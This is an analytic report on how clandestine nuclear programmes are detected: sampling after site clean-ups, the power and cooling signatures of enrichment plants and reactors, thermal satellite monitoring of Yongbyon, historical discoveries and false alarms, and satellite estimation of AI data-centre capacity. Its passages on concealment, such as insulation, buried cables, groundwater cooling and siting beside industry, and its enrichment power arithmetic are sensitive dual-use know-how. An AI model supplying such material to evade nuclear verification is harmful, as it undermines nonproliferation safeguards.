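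Inspectors still have to sample the right spot, and some work releases hardly any dust. Machining a piece of uranium metal contaminates the surroundings much more than storing it in a sealed box. A comparison of the sites suggests that how crews clean also matters.

| Site | What crews did | When inspectors took samples | Uranium particles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kibar | Demolished the ruin, buried it and built on top | June 2008, nine months after the strike | A significant number |
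| Place related to al-Kibar | Landscaped the ground and removed containers | 2024, about 16 years later | A significant number |
| Lavizan-Shian | Razed the buildings and removed soil | June 2004, at least three months after the razing | None |
| Parchin | Demolished nearby structures, scraped earth, laid asphalt | September 2015, over three years after the work began | Two |
| Turquzabad | Removed containers and cleaned part of the site | February 2019, within months | Many, of several kinds |

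Carrying soil away seems to have worked better than burying or rearranging it, but five sites are too few to prove a rule, especially as nobody knows how much uranium was originally at each one. Waiting did not help Syria much, because uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years.

A clean-up makes a state look guilty. al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) argues that if al-Kibar had been innocent, Syria could easily have allayed suspicion by inviting journalists to see it. Assad had told the BBC that the building was military, unfinished and empty. A state may have innocent reasons to clear a bombed military site, such as hiding missile parts from an enemy, but these don't explain why Syria also refused the IAEA's offer to protect its military secrets.

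Even so, a guilty state may do better to clear a site and look guilty than to leave the evidence in place. An observer might think a bombed building equally likely to have been a reactor or something else, and expect a state to clear the ruin this thoroughly 90 per cent of the time if it was hiding a reactor and 30 per cent of the time if it was hiding something else. Seeing the ruin cleared should then raise the observer's estimate of the probability of a reactor from 50 to 75 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. Inspectors who found a reactor core in an uncleared ruin, however, would have been certain. Syria left inspectors with strong suspicion instead of near-certain proof, and avoided any penalty from the Security Council.

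Most of the later evidence against Syria and Iran came from things they had chosen to keep. Syria kept its fuel rods and graphite, which it could have used in another reactor. Iran kept its contaminated equipment at Turquzabad and its weapons documents in a warehouse. Destroying these things would have been safer, but both states would have lost much of what their programmes had produced.

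## Electric power and cooling as evidence

Crews can remove evidence from a closed site, but a running plant has to take in energy and get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, whether it powers a pump or a magnet. A reactor also makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, far more than the electricity it uses. If the plant doesn't remove heat as fast as it builds up, it gets hotter until something fails.

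### How much power each route needs

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, a study of how to check a proposed ban on making bomb material, gives the standard formula:

D = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(e) = (2e − 1) × ln(e / (1 − e))

D is the number of units. P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and natural uranium feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. For 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, roughly one bomb's worth, D is about 4,800 if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and about 5,200 if it contains 0.25 per cent, so 5,000 is a fair round figure.

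A gaseous diffusion plant uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, according to Bernstein's *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (2001). Zhang gives a range of 2,300 to 3,000. At Bernstein's figure, the 5,000 units needed for one bomb take 12 million kilowatt-hours. Over a year, that is an average of 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,100 American homes use, so a diffusion plant making one bomb a year would not need a conspicuous power supply.

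The diffusion plants that governments built were conspicuous because they were much larger. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, drew about 2,260 megawatts at full capacity. By 1945 the Oak Ridge plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Even a small diffusion plant's size would probably expose it before its electricity use did.

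Bernstein estimates that centrifuges use about a tenth as much energy as diffusion, or about 140 kilowatts for the same output. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives 200 kilowatts for 1,000 Pakistani machines, or 350 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work. More efficient machines that needed only 100 kilowatt-hours per unit would average less than 60 kilowatts for the same output. A large supermarket uses about 200 kilowatts, and Kemp points out that a single diesel generator could run the whole plant.

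Calutrons need far more power than either, because their magnets and ion beams draw it continuously while producing very little uranium. The Federation of American Scientists described a 150-megawatt substation at Tarmiya, where Iraq planned to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. A diffusion plant could make that much on less than 1 megawatt. The substation's rating is only an upper limit on the power Tarmiya used, and Iraq may have allowed a generous margin. But even a third of that rating would be about 60 times what diffusion needs.

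| Route | Yearly output | Average electricity | Heat to get rid of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons, as planned at Tarmiya | 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Up to 150 MW | About the same |
| Gaseous diffusion | 25 kg of uranium at 90% | 1.3 to 1.7 MW | About the same |
| Centrifuges | 25 kg of uranium at 90% | 0.14 to 0.2 MW | About the same |
| 25 MW reactor | Up to 9 kg of plutonium | Small, mostly for pumps and blowers | 25 MW |

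For one bomb a year, a reactor gives off more than 100 times as much heat as a centrifuge plant.

### Air, water or ground

If the operators of a 25-megawatt reactor warm river water by 10°C, the flow they need is the heat divided by the density of water, its heat capacity and the rise in temperature:

25,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) ≈ 0.6 cubic metres a second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 70 minutes. *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016) gives a flow for a 30-megawatt reactor that scales to the same figure. At al-Kibar, pumping the water up 60 metres from the Euphrates would have taken at least 350 kilowatts of power, more than a small centrifuge plant uses in total. Kelley notes that the IAEA judged the pump house had enough electricity for a 25-megawatt reactor.

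The reactor's heat would warm a large river, carrying 500 cubic metres a second, by only about a hundredth of a degree once the water had mixed. Searchers therefore look for the warm plume near the outlet, before it mixes, or for a patch of open water in winter ice.

A cooling tower releases heat into the air by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C, so a tower for the same reactor would use only about 10 litres a second and could stand far from any river. But a natural-draught tower is tens of metres tall and gives off a white plume of droplets. Dry coolers, which pass air over pipes like a car radiator, produce no plume, but they are large, expensive and warm enough to show up on thermal images.

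A cooling pond needs a large surface area because still water loses heat slowly. Zhang estimates 2 to 8 square kilometres for 1,000 megawatts, which scales down to 5 to 20 hectares for a 25-megawatt reactor.

In the 1940s, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, urged Lavrenti Beria, its political overseer, to build the Mayak plutonium complex beside a lake. Kim and colleagues quote his warning that steam from cooling towers, especially in winter, would compromise the site's concealment.

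### What thermal satellites have detected

A thermal sensor averages the temperature across each pixel, so a small hot object can look the same as a large warm one. Zhang describes a sensor's threshold as the area of a pixel multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can register. These are his figures for the civilian sensors available in 2000.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Smallest difference | Threshold (m² × °C) |
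|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | 0.5 to 1°C | 7,000 to 14,000 |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | 0.5 to 1°C | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2°C | 1,600 |

Zhang applies the thresholds to the cooling towers of Britain's diffusion plant at Capenhurst. The top of each tower covered about 80 square metres, and the plume was about 10°C warmer than the air. Multiplying the two gives 800 m²·°C, so a single tower would fall below all three thresholds. But five towers would fit in one Landsat-5 pixel. If their plumes spread to four times the area of the tower tops, the total would be 16,000, enough for even the least sensitive sensor to detect.

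Ordinary photographs can show the plumes too. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, used declassified American spy photographs to show what commercial satellites with 1-metre resolution could detect. One from 1971, with a resolution of about 1.8 metres, shows plumes rising from the cooling towers of two Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7. Those reactors ran at about 1,200 and 1,900 megawatts, so each produced at least 48 times as much heat as al-Kibar.

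The early thermal detections also involved very large plants. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat-5 images showed that warm water no longer flowed into the cooling pond shared by the plant's four reactors, which meant that all four had stopped. In 1987 a Landsat-5 image of the lake at Mayak showed a plume up to 10°C warmer than the rest of the water. Using the lake for cooling had avoided the steam that worried Kurchatov, but satellites with thermal sensors, which did not exist when he wrote, could detect the warm water.

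Smaller plants were harder to detect. The Carnegie Endowment compared Landsat images of a 60-megawatt research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York, from a day it was running and a day it was not, and found no convincing sign of its heat. China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou would have used about 86 megawatts at full capacity. Zhang found no obvious heat from its roof in a 1989 image, though the plant may have been idle that day.

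Bernstein made the most careful test of an enrichment plant, using Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth. The diffusion equipment was in three buildings, each with a roof of more than 11 hectares. The roofs were about 11 to 12°C warmer than the surroundings on a windy day in February 1991, and 18 to 22°C warmer on a calm day in March 1994. Sunlight contributed to the difference, but Bernstein calculated that the machinery alone would keep the roofs at least 5 or 6°C above the air temperature even in summer.

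Bernstein had less success detecting a partial shutdown. By 1994 the operators had turned off nearly 90 per cent of the stages in one building, and its roof had cooled by about 4°C relative to the roof of another. But the supplier's image processing could have caused up to half of this difference. Cloud also left only 50 usable images out of about 200 taken over ten years, or five a year. Bernstein thought that was frequent enough, since restarting part of a diffusion plant takes months. A reactor likewise has to run for weeks to make a useful amount of plutonium, so satellites have many more chances to detect it than they had to spot the crews at Pokhran.

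### Newer tests at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon is a good place to test thermal imagery on small plants, because other evidence often shows whether the plants there are running. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024, with a resolution of about 100 metres. CSIS's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* reports strong heat at one or both of the site's reactors in eight months and only weak heat in seven others. In February 2023 the older reactor was running, but the image showed no distinguishable heat from it.

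The study found no case of strong heat from a reactor known to be off. CSIS concluded that a strong signal probably means a reactor is running. That is reasonable, but the study describes only three interruptions, so there were few chances for a false alarm. A weak signal is very little evidence that a reactor is off.

The river at Yongbyon was sometimes more informative than the buildings. CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe in early 2022, when the rest of the river had frozen. The open water is better evidence of warm discharge than a warm patch alone, because the sun also warms rocks and sand in shallow water.

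In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that took finer thermal images, which could distinguish the heat of individual buildings. According to SatVu's *Use case* (2024), its images showed little heat from Yongbyon on 28 October 2023, but by 23 November both reactors and the water leaving a pumping station were warm. CSIS had found only a weak pattern in its Landsat image for November, but the two images may be from different days, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Stanford researchers also used the new images and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running (Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024)).

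In the summer of 2025 North Korea renovated the older reactor's building, and its heat seemed to disappear. Bruce Songhak Chung, a remote-sensing analyst in South Korea, thinks the builders added insulation. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* reports that in April the reactor area was 3 to 4°C warmer than the average around it. On 3 November the building measured 3 to 4°C, cooler than its surroundings, while the cooling water by the river bank measured 8°C.

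Chung also reported, in Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, that the building was colder than the river that December. The weather could explain this, since the air was between −2 and −7°C and unfrozen river water cannot be much below zero. New paint or roofing may also explain part of the change, because it can alter how strongly a surface radiates heat. Bernstein estimated that a 5 per cent change in this property shifts the measured temperature by 2 or 3°C.

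Chung does not claim to know whether North Korea wanted to save heat or to avoid detection by satellites. Either way, the renovation did not hide the reactor, because its cooling water was still melting ice along the bank in January 2026.

### What hides power and heat, and what it costs

Insulation is fairly cheap, but it only keeps heat from leaving through the walls and roof. The heat then has to leave some other way, usually in the cooling water.

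Burying a power cable, as at Tarmiya, avoids the need for pylons but leaves the substation where the cable starts in view. Burial typically costs several times as much as an overhead line, and the trench is visible until the builders fill it in. A state with a small plant may not need to bury anything, because an ordinary overhead line reveals little about what it supplies. In *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues judged from the size of the poles that the line to that site carried 11 to 33 kilovolts. Such a line can supply at least a few megawatts, which is enough for centrifuges but also for many other uses, and they could not establish what the site was for.

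A plant that generates its own electricity doesn't need a power line, but it does need fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 200-kilowatt centrifuge plant would need one 30,000-litre tanker every 25 days, which would be unlikely to attract attention. A 1.4-megawatt diffusion plant would need one every three or four days. A calutron plant drawing 150 megawatts would need 30 tankers a day, or a power station with its own fuel store and chimneys. The generators also release more energy as heat than they supply as electricity, which makes the whole site warmer.

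Sending the heat into a river avoids the cooling tower and its plume, but it limits the builder to a few sites and requires pumps, pipes and an outlet. Mixing the warm water with a larger flow before it reaches the surface makes the warm plume in the river fainter, but requires more pipework or pumping.

Putting the heat underground would leave even less to see. Kim and colleagues studied a reactor cooled by groundwater drawn from one well and returned through another. They knew of no confirmed example, but Albright and colleagues point to a 20-megawatt US Army reactor at Fort Greely, Alaska, that took its cooling water from a deep well and returned it to the ground. The builder would need suitable rock and, in typical conditions, wells several kilometres apart. Wells also clog, and if the supply well failed, the reactor could overheat and release radioactive material that others could detect.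 The study by Kim and colleagues is a feasibility calculation, so the practical difficulties may be greater.

A state can also put a secret plant beside heavy industry. Bernstein lists unrelated heat sources among the possible countermeasures to thermal monitoring. At Yongbyon on 1 July 2023, the strongest heat near the older reactor came from a foundry, whether or not anyone intended it to hide the reactor's heat. Power lines and fuel deliveries are also normal at a large factory. But the factory's workers, suppliers and visitors may notice the secret plant, and someone with access to the factory's accounts could compare its electricity use with its output.

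### Why centrifuges mostly escape

Power and heat are most useful for detecting reactors, because even a small one must continuously shed tens of megawatts of heat. Kemp, interviewed in MIT News' *Explained*, called heat the first clue to secret plutonium production and said the ways of hiding it were "not simple". A reprocessing plant produces no comparable heat, so thermal images would miss it. A calutron plant's power supply is hard to hide but, as Tarmiya showed, easy to mistake for that of an ordinary factory. Hot roofs, cooling towers and switchyards reveal large diffusion plants.

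A centrifuge plant has none of these. Zhang calculated that a satellite would need a resolution of 20 metres and a sensitivity of 0.1°C to detect the plant's heat through its roof. No civilian satellite came close in 2000. Today's sharpest thermal satellites have the resolution, but analysts still have to distinguish the plant from other warm buildings.

A centrifuge plant is hard to identify by its heat because its gas is at low pressure, so the hall can stay close to room temperature. In a diffusion plant, the uranium gas typically has to stay above 70°C so that it does not condense or freeze, and the hall gets very hot. Bernstein used a formula for heat passing through a roof to show that a hall at 60°C would make the roof about 14°C warmer than the air on a 4°C day. For a hall at 25°C, the same formula gives a roof about 5°C warmer than the air, as it would for an office or workshop with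 the same roof and indoor temperature.

Thermal images may not reliably show whether a centrifuge plant is running. The UN's experts judged that the plant at Yongbyon ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024, but CSIS's images showed strong heat there in 12 of the months it examined and weak or almost no heat in 14. All eight readings from December, January and February were weak, although heat from inside a building should stand out best in winter. CSIS warned that the plant's dark roofs absorb sunlight, so much of the heat in the other months may have come from the sun.

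Kemp would rather look for the dust that forms when uranium gas leaks into the air. He has proposed a network of cheap sensors that would detect the dust's chemical bonds and narrow the search to a few buildings. But leaks are rare, and in 2018 nobody had a detector sensitive and cheap enough. Kemp (2016) reviewed heat, chemical and other environmental signs in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* and found that no state had deployed a robust detection system, partly because simple countermeasures could defeat one. He concluded that verifying nuclear agreements over the long term would have to rely on other methods.

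## What gave the programmes away

Satellites could photograph all of these sites, but the photographs alone rarely exposed a weapons programme. The table compares the cases. Many of its dates for when a programme was suspected and when it was known for certain come from officials' own accounts, and may be too early because officials like to show that they found out early.

| Case | What the state hid | Work began | Outsiders first suspected | Outsiders were sure | What made them sure |
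|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, calutrons | Existence of the prototypes at Tuwaitha; purpose of Tarmiya | Early 1980s | Before the 1991 war, from one weak human report | June to July 1991 | A defector, inspectors' photographs and Iraq's admission |
| India, 1995 | Timing | 1995 | By early December 1995 | Never entirely, but Washington protested | Satellite photographs |
| India, 1998 | Timing | April 1998 | 11 May, about three hours before the test, by one account | 11 May, after the test | India's announcement and seismic records |
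| Syria, al-Kibar | Purpose | About 2001 | 2001, from contacts with North Korea | Spring 2007 (United States); September 2026 (IAEA) | Photographs from inside; later, excavation and fuel |
| Iran, Natanz | Existence and purpose | Before August 2002 | August 2002, in public | February 2003 | An exiled opposition group, then an IAEA visit |
| Iran, Fordow | Purpose | Tunnels from 2002 to 2004; again from 2006 | 2006 | Early 2009 | Pooled intelligence, mostly still secret |

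### What photographs could settle

In 1995 satellite photographs were enough for the United States to act, because it already knew that Pokhran was a nuclear test site and only had to notice activity there. At the other sites analysts had to work out what a building or tunnel was for, and they usually learned this from people, documents or ground-level photographs.

Analysts mostly used imagery to find the site, as at al-Kibar, or to check a story. At Tarmiya it misled interpreters, who used it to dismiss a correct report from a human source. Fordow comes closest to a discovery that began with imagery, if that is how analysts noticed the anti-aircraft battery, but they still took about three years to become confident.

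Libya's purchases gave away its secret centrifuge programme. Bowen and colleagues describe how, in October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the interception of the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Libya renounced its programme that December. Israel had missed the purchases, and reportedly found al-Kibar when it rechecked its intelligence on the whole region for anything else it had missed.

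Uranium particles have been more useful for confirming suspicions than for raising them. Shetty reports, for example, that the 2024 Syrian samples came from three places that the IAEA already considered "functionally related" to the reactor.

Outsiders can know where nuclear material is and still misjudge what it is. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* reports that in August 2026 American officials described the material Syria had just disclosed as yellowcake, a refined uranium ore. Inspectors broke through walls and found uranium metal, most of it already made into fuel rods.

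### The programmes nobody has found

The table can only include programmes that somebody discovered. Programmes are more likely to be discovered if an insider talks, so the table probably exaggerates how often insiders give programmes away. Suppose ten states each hid a plant, and insiders leaked information about five of the plants. If outsiders found all five of those but only one of the others, insiders would have leaked information about five of the six plants in the table, compared with five of all ten.

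Parts of a programme can stay hidden after the programme is exposed. Syria's reactor had been public knowledge for almost 19 years before inspectors saw the fuel made for it. If Assad had stayed in power, the fuel might still be hidden behind walls.

In his review of how well nuclear treaty inspections have worked, Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as Yugoslavia's research and South Korea's purchases. None acquired a bomb while it was a member, though North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal.

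This record is good evidence that inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss undeclared ones. A few failures are enough to show this, and any undiscovered programmes would add to them. The record is much weaker evidence that the Additional Protocol has solved the problem. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested at finding secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while applying it. Inspectors did use the protocol in Iran to sample three suspected sites, and found uranium particles at all of them.

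Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full safeguards. This seems inconsistent with Iraq's crash programme of 1990, in which Iraq planned to use reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection.

Baker does not think there could be many programmes that nobody knows about. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one, and of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New governments also sometimes disclose their predecessors' secrets. This argument is convincing for finished arsenals, but less so for a state that builds a small centrifuge plant and stops there, because it gains nothing by announcing the plant.

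### Iraq in 2002

After 1991, Western analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and had destroyed equipment without keeping records. After the inspectors left in December 1998, analysts had little fresh information. Many attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The US Senate's intelligence committee criticised this habit in 2004.

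In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets, and they were right. Purchases can also mislead analysts, especially when the goods have non-nuclear uses.

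By Bayes' rule, finding nothing can raise the probability of a secret programme only if a guilty state is more likely than an innocent one to show nothing, which is very unlikely. As with the missing features at al-Kibar, Iraq's skill at hiding things was a reason to lower suspicion only a little, not to raise it. (Seeing a state hide something, as inspectors did at Falluja in 1991, is different, because then there is something to explain.)

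Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They could enter buildings and take samples, so their failure to find anything should have counted for much more than a lack of evidence in satellite images. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later, and investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

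Bowen and colleagues argue that the controversy over Iraq has obscured intelligence successes in Libya, Iran and Syria. They also cite a British review led by Lord Butler, which said agencies should learn from "misjudgements in both directions". After 1991, the agencies had learned mainly from missing a programme.

### Hasaka, Kumchang-ri and Qusayr

Some reasonable suspicions turned out to be wrong. The Hasaka Spinning Factory, in north-eastern Syria, attracted attention because its floor plan closely matched an enrichment plant design that Khan's network had given to Libya, the Associated Press (2011) reported. The IAEA also had letters between Khan and a Syrian official, Muhidin Issa, who had proposed scientific cooperation after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

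By 2011, hardly anyone disputed that the Hasaka site was a working textile factory, but some suspected that Syria had originally meant it for centrifuges. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis relayed a reader's observation that the site had no high-voltage lines, which either kind of plant would need. He wondered whether the lines were buried, which he said would be "an excellent sign of concealment and deception". This was only a passing thought, but it shows how easily a missing feature can become a reason for suspicion.

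The German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger settled the matter by finding the project's chief engineer, Jürgen Grobe, who said the Hasaka complex had always been a textile factory (Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka*, 2011). Grobe said it was finished in 1981, according to Associated Press' *Engineer*. The Carnegie Endowment dates Libya's plans to about 20 years later, so the complex's resemblance to them was probably a coincidence.

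Checking Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, was far more expensive. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and that the military crew that built the Yongbyon nuclear centre was also working on the site. Some analysts thought the pipelines and nearby dams were for cooling a reactor. FAS's *Kumchangni* puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, more than 50 times what Fordow's centrifuge halls would have needed. According to Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*, The New York Times reported in August 1998 that thousands of workers were digging into the mountain and that American analysts expected a reactor and a reprocessing centre.

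North Korea first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It later accepted 600,000 tons of food instead, worth about the same amount. In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site, measuring and filming all the underground areas of the main complex. In a statement printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the State Department said that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and that there was no indication anyone had ever installed equipment. North Korea had had nine months since the newspaper report to clear the site, but it could not easily have changed the size and layout of the tunnels, which the Americans judged unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. But they said North Korea could adapt the site for one later, with substantial changes.

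The area may have had a nuclear use after all. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) identify a probable site for testing the explosives used in nuclear weapons, about one kilometre from the tunnels. Officials from the region had told them that such a site existed but not where it was, so they searched Google Earth and found a candidate. Another group had earlier labelled the same place a missile launch site. The finding does not support the suspicions of 1998, because those were about a reactor and the oldest image they cite is from 2010.

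The underground site at Qusayr, in western Syria, remains unexplained. In 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that it held 8,000 fuel rods and might contain a reactor or an enrichment plant. Albright and colleagues checked these claims against satellite images. They confirmed a guard house, five other buildings and a power line, and saw what was probably a drilling rig where a well had been reported. They also found that somebody had spread white limestone from the digging down the valley and covered it with brown earth. They could not confirm the fuel rods or establish what the site was for. Others have described it as a weapons store for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, or as a missile base.

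Albright and colleagues noted that Qusayr, like al-Kibar, had no perimeter fence, and that leaving out visible security is a common way to hide a sensitive site. But most places without a fence are not hiding anything. The figure of 8,000 rods is also ambiguous. Yongbyon's reactor holds about that many, so the number could have come from somebody who knew about Syria's fuel or from somebody who assumed the two reactors were alike. The fuel was discovered in 2026, but its location remains undisclosed, so the question is still not settled.

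### Whether detection is gaining on concealment

Detection has improved more for some activities than for others. Satellites now pass over places like Pokhran far more often, but no state is known to have a reliable way of finding a small centrifuge plant from a distance.

Outsiders took roughly ten years to be sure about Iraq's calutrons, six for al-Kibar and three for Fordow, counting from 2006. The falling times may not mean that discovery is getting faster, because a recent programme can appear in the record only if somebody found it quickly. If a state began a plant in 2015 and it takes 20 years to find, nobody will be able to count it until 2035.

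Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between two groups of technologies. One helps a state build a bomb in secret, and includes 3D printing and AI models that can replace scarce experts. The other helps outsiders detect the attempt, and includes better sensors and software for analysing images. Each side has a score. The proliferators start at 20 and rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors start at 50 and gain 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. If G is the proliferators' score minus the detectors', the chance of detecting an attempt is

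0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × G))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 55 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that a state starts a secret weapons programme every 20 years on average. They calculate the chance that at least one goes undetected within ten years, with the ordinary improvements in detection and with three much larger ones.

| Growth of technologies that aid proliferation | Ordinary improvements | Three large improvements |
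|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 33% | 32% |

At the fastest rate, even large improvements in detection barely help. If more states also try for a bomb once detection has fallen far behind, the 33 per cent rises to 76 per cent, or to 59 per cent with the large improvements in detection. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to control the spread of the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

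Most of these numbers are assumptions. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores, the ceiling, the size and dates of the improvements, and the lead at which more states would try. They say the model is meant to structure analysis, not to predict. The growth rates come from trends in technologies such as 3D printing, computer chips and AI, but nobody has measured whether the ability to hide a nuclear plant grows at the same pace. For example, AI may help a state design a reactor faster, but the reactor will still give off heat.

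Discovered programmes give some support to the assumed rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog count four since 1991, but those of Iraq and North Korea began earlier. The other two, over 34 years, give a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to their assumption of 0.05, but any undiscovered programmes would raise the true rate. They based the 0.4 in the formula on the IAEA's aim of a 90 per cent chance of detecting large diversions of nuclear material. That aim mainly concerns material that inspectors already know about, and finding a hidden plant is much harder. At the starting scores, the formula gives a better than 99.99 per cent chance of detection, which is far too optimistic for a small centrifuge plant.

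The excellent result for slow growth also depends on stopping after ten years. The three large improvements bring the detectors to 82 points, which the proliferators pass about four months into the eleventh year. The risk would then rise quickly unless the detectors improved further.

The 0.1 in the formula is the minimum chance that outsiders detect a programme, however well it is hidden, for example because somebody talks. Allison and Herzog write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But by their formula, this would reduce the expected number of undetected programmes by only about 6 per cent. Halving that number would require a minimum chance of 55 per cent.

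## What a large AI computing site shows from outside

Agreements to limit or slow development of the most powerful AI systems would need some proof that nobody is running a large computing site in secret. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, call the search for undeclared sites a central challenge for such agreements.

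### An AI data centre from above

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips. A large site needs a power supply like a calutron plant's and cooling like a reactor's, and much of this equipment is outdoors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a large AI computing site. The chips sit in halls, which are usually the largest buildings on the site and have flat, pale roofs. A warehouse can look similar, but it has lorries and loading bays along its edges, while a data hall has cooling equipment beside it or on its roof. Air-cooled chillers are boxes the shape of shipping containers, with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans. Backup diesel generators stand in evenly spaced rows and have no fans. If the site generates its own power, it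 may also have gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

Transmission lines end at a substation, typically a grey concrete yard full of transformers and steel frames. In China and the Gulf, operators often put substations indoors. Most of these features are visible in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller.

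Construction is easier to follow than operation. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install the cooling equipment and substations. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold. The whole project normally takes 18 to 30 months, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Even a satellite that took one clear picture a week would get about 80 in 18 months.

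Images can also contradict what a builder says. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at the 100-megawatt data centre it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and in August the eastern end still had no steel.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this non-profit research institute estimates the capacity of AI data centres. It starts with the cooling equipment because, as one of its researchers told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, there is often little public information about a site's power. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans.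 Epoch then calculates

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computers and their network. The cooling overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

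One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower, so one tower could have removed all the heat from the reactor at al-Kibar. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a total of 212 megawatts, within 1 per cent of the model's estimate. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power, so at a PUE of 1.2 the computers in this building could use 175 to 210 megawatts.

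Epoch then uses records of the chips the owner had acquired by that date to work out which ones it probably installed. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

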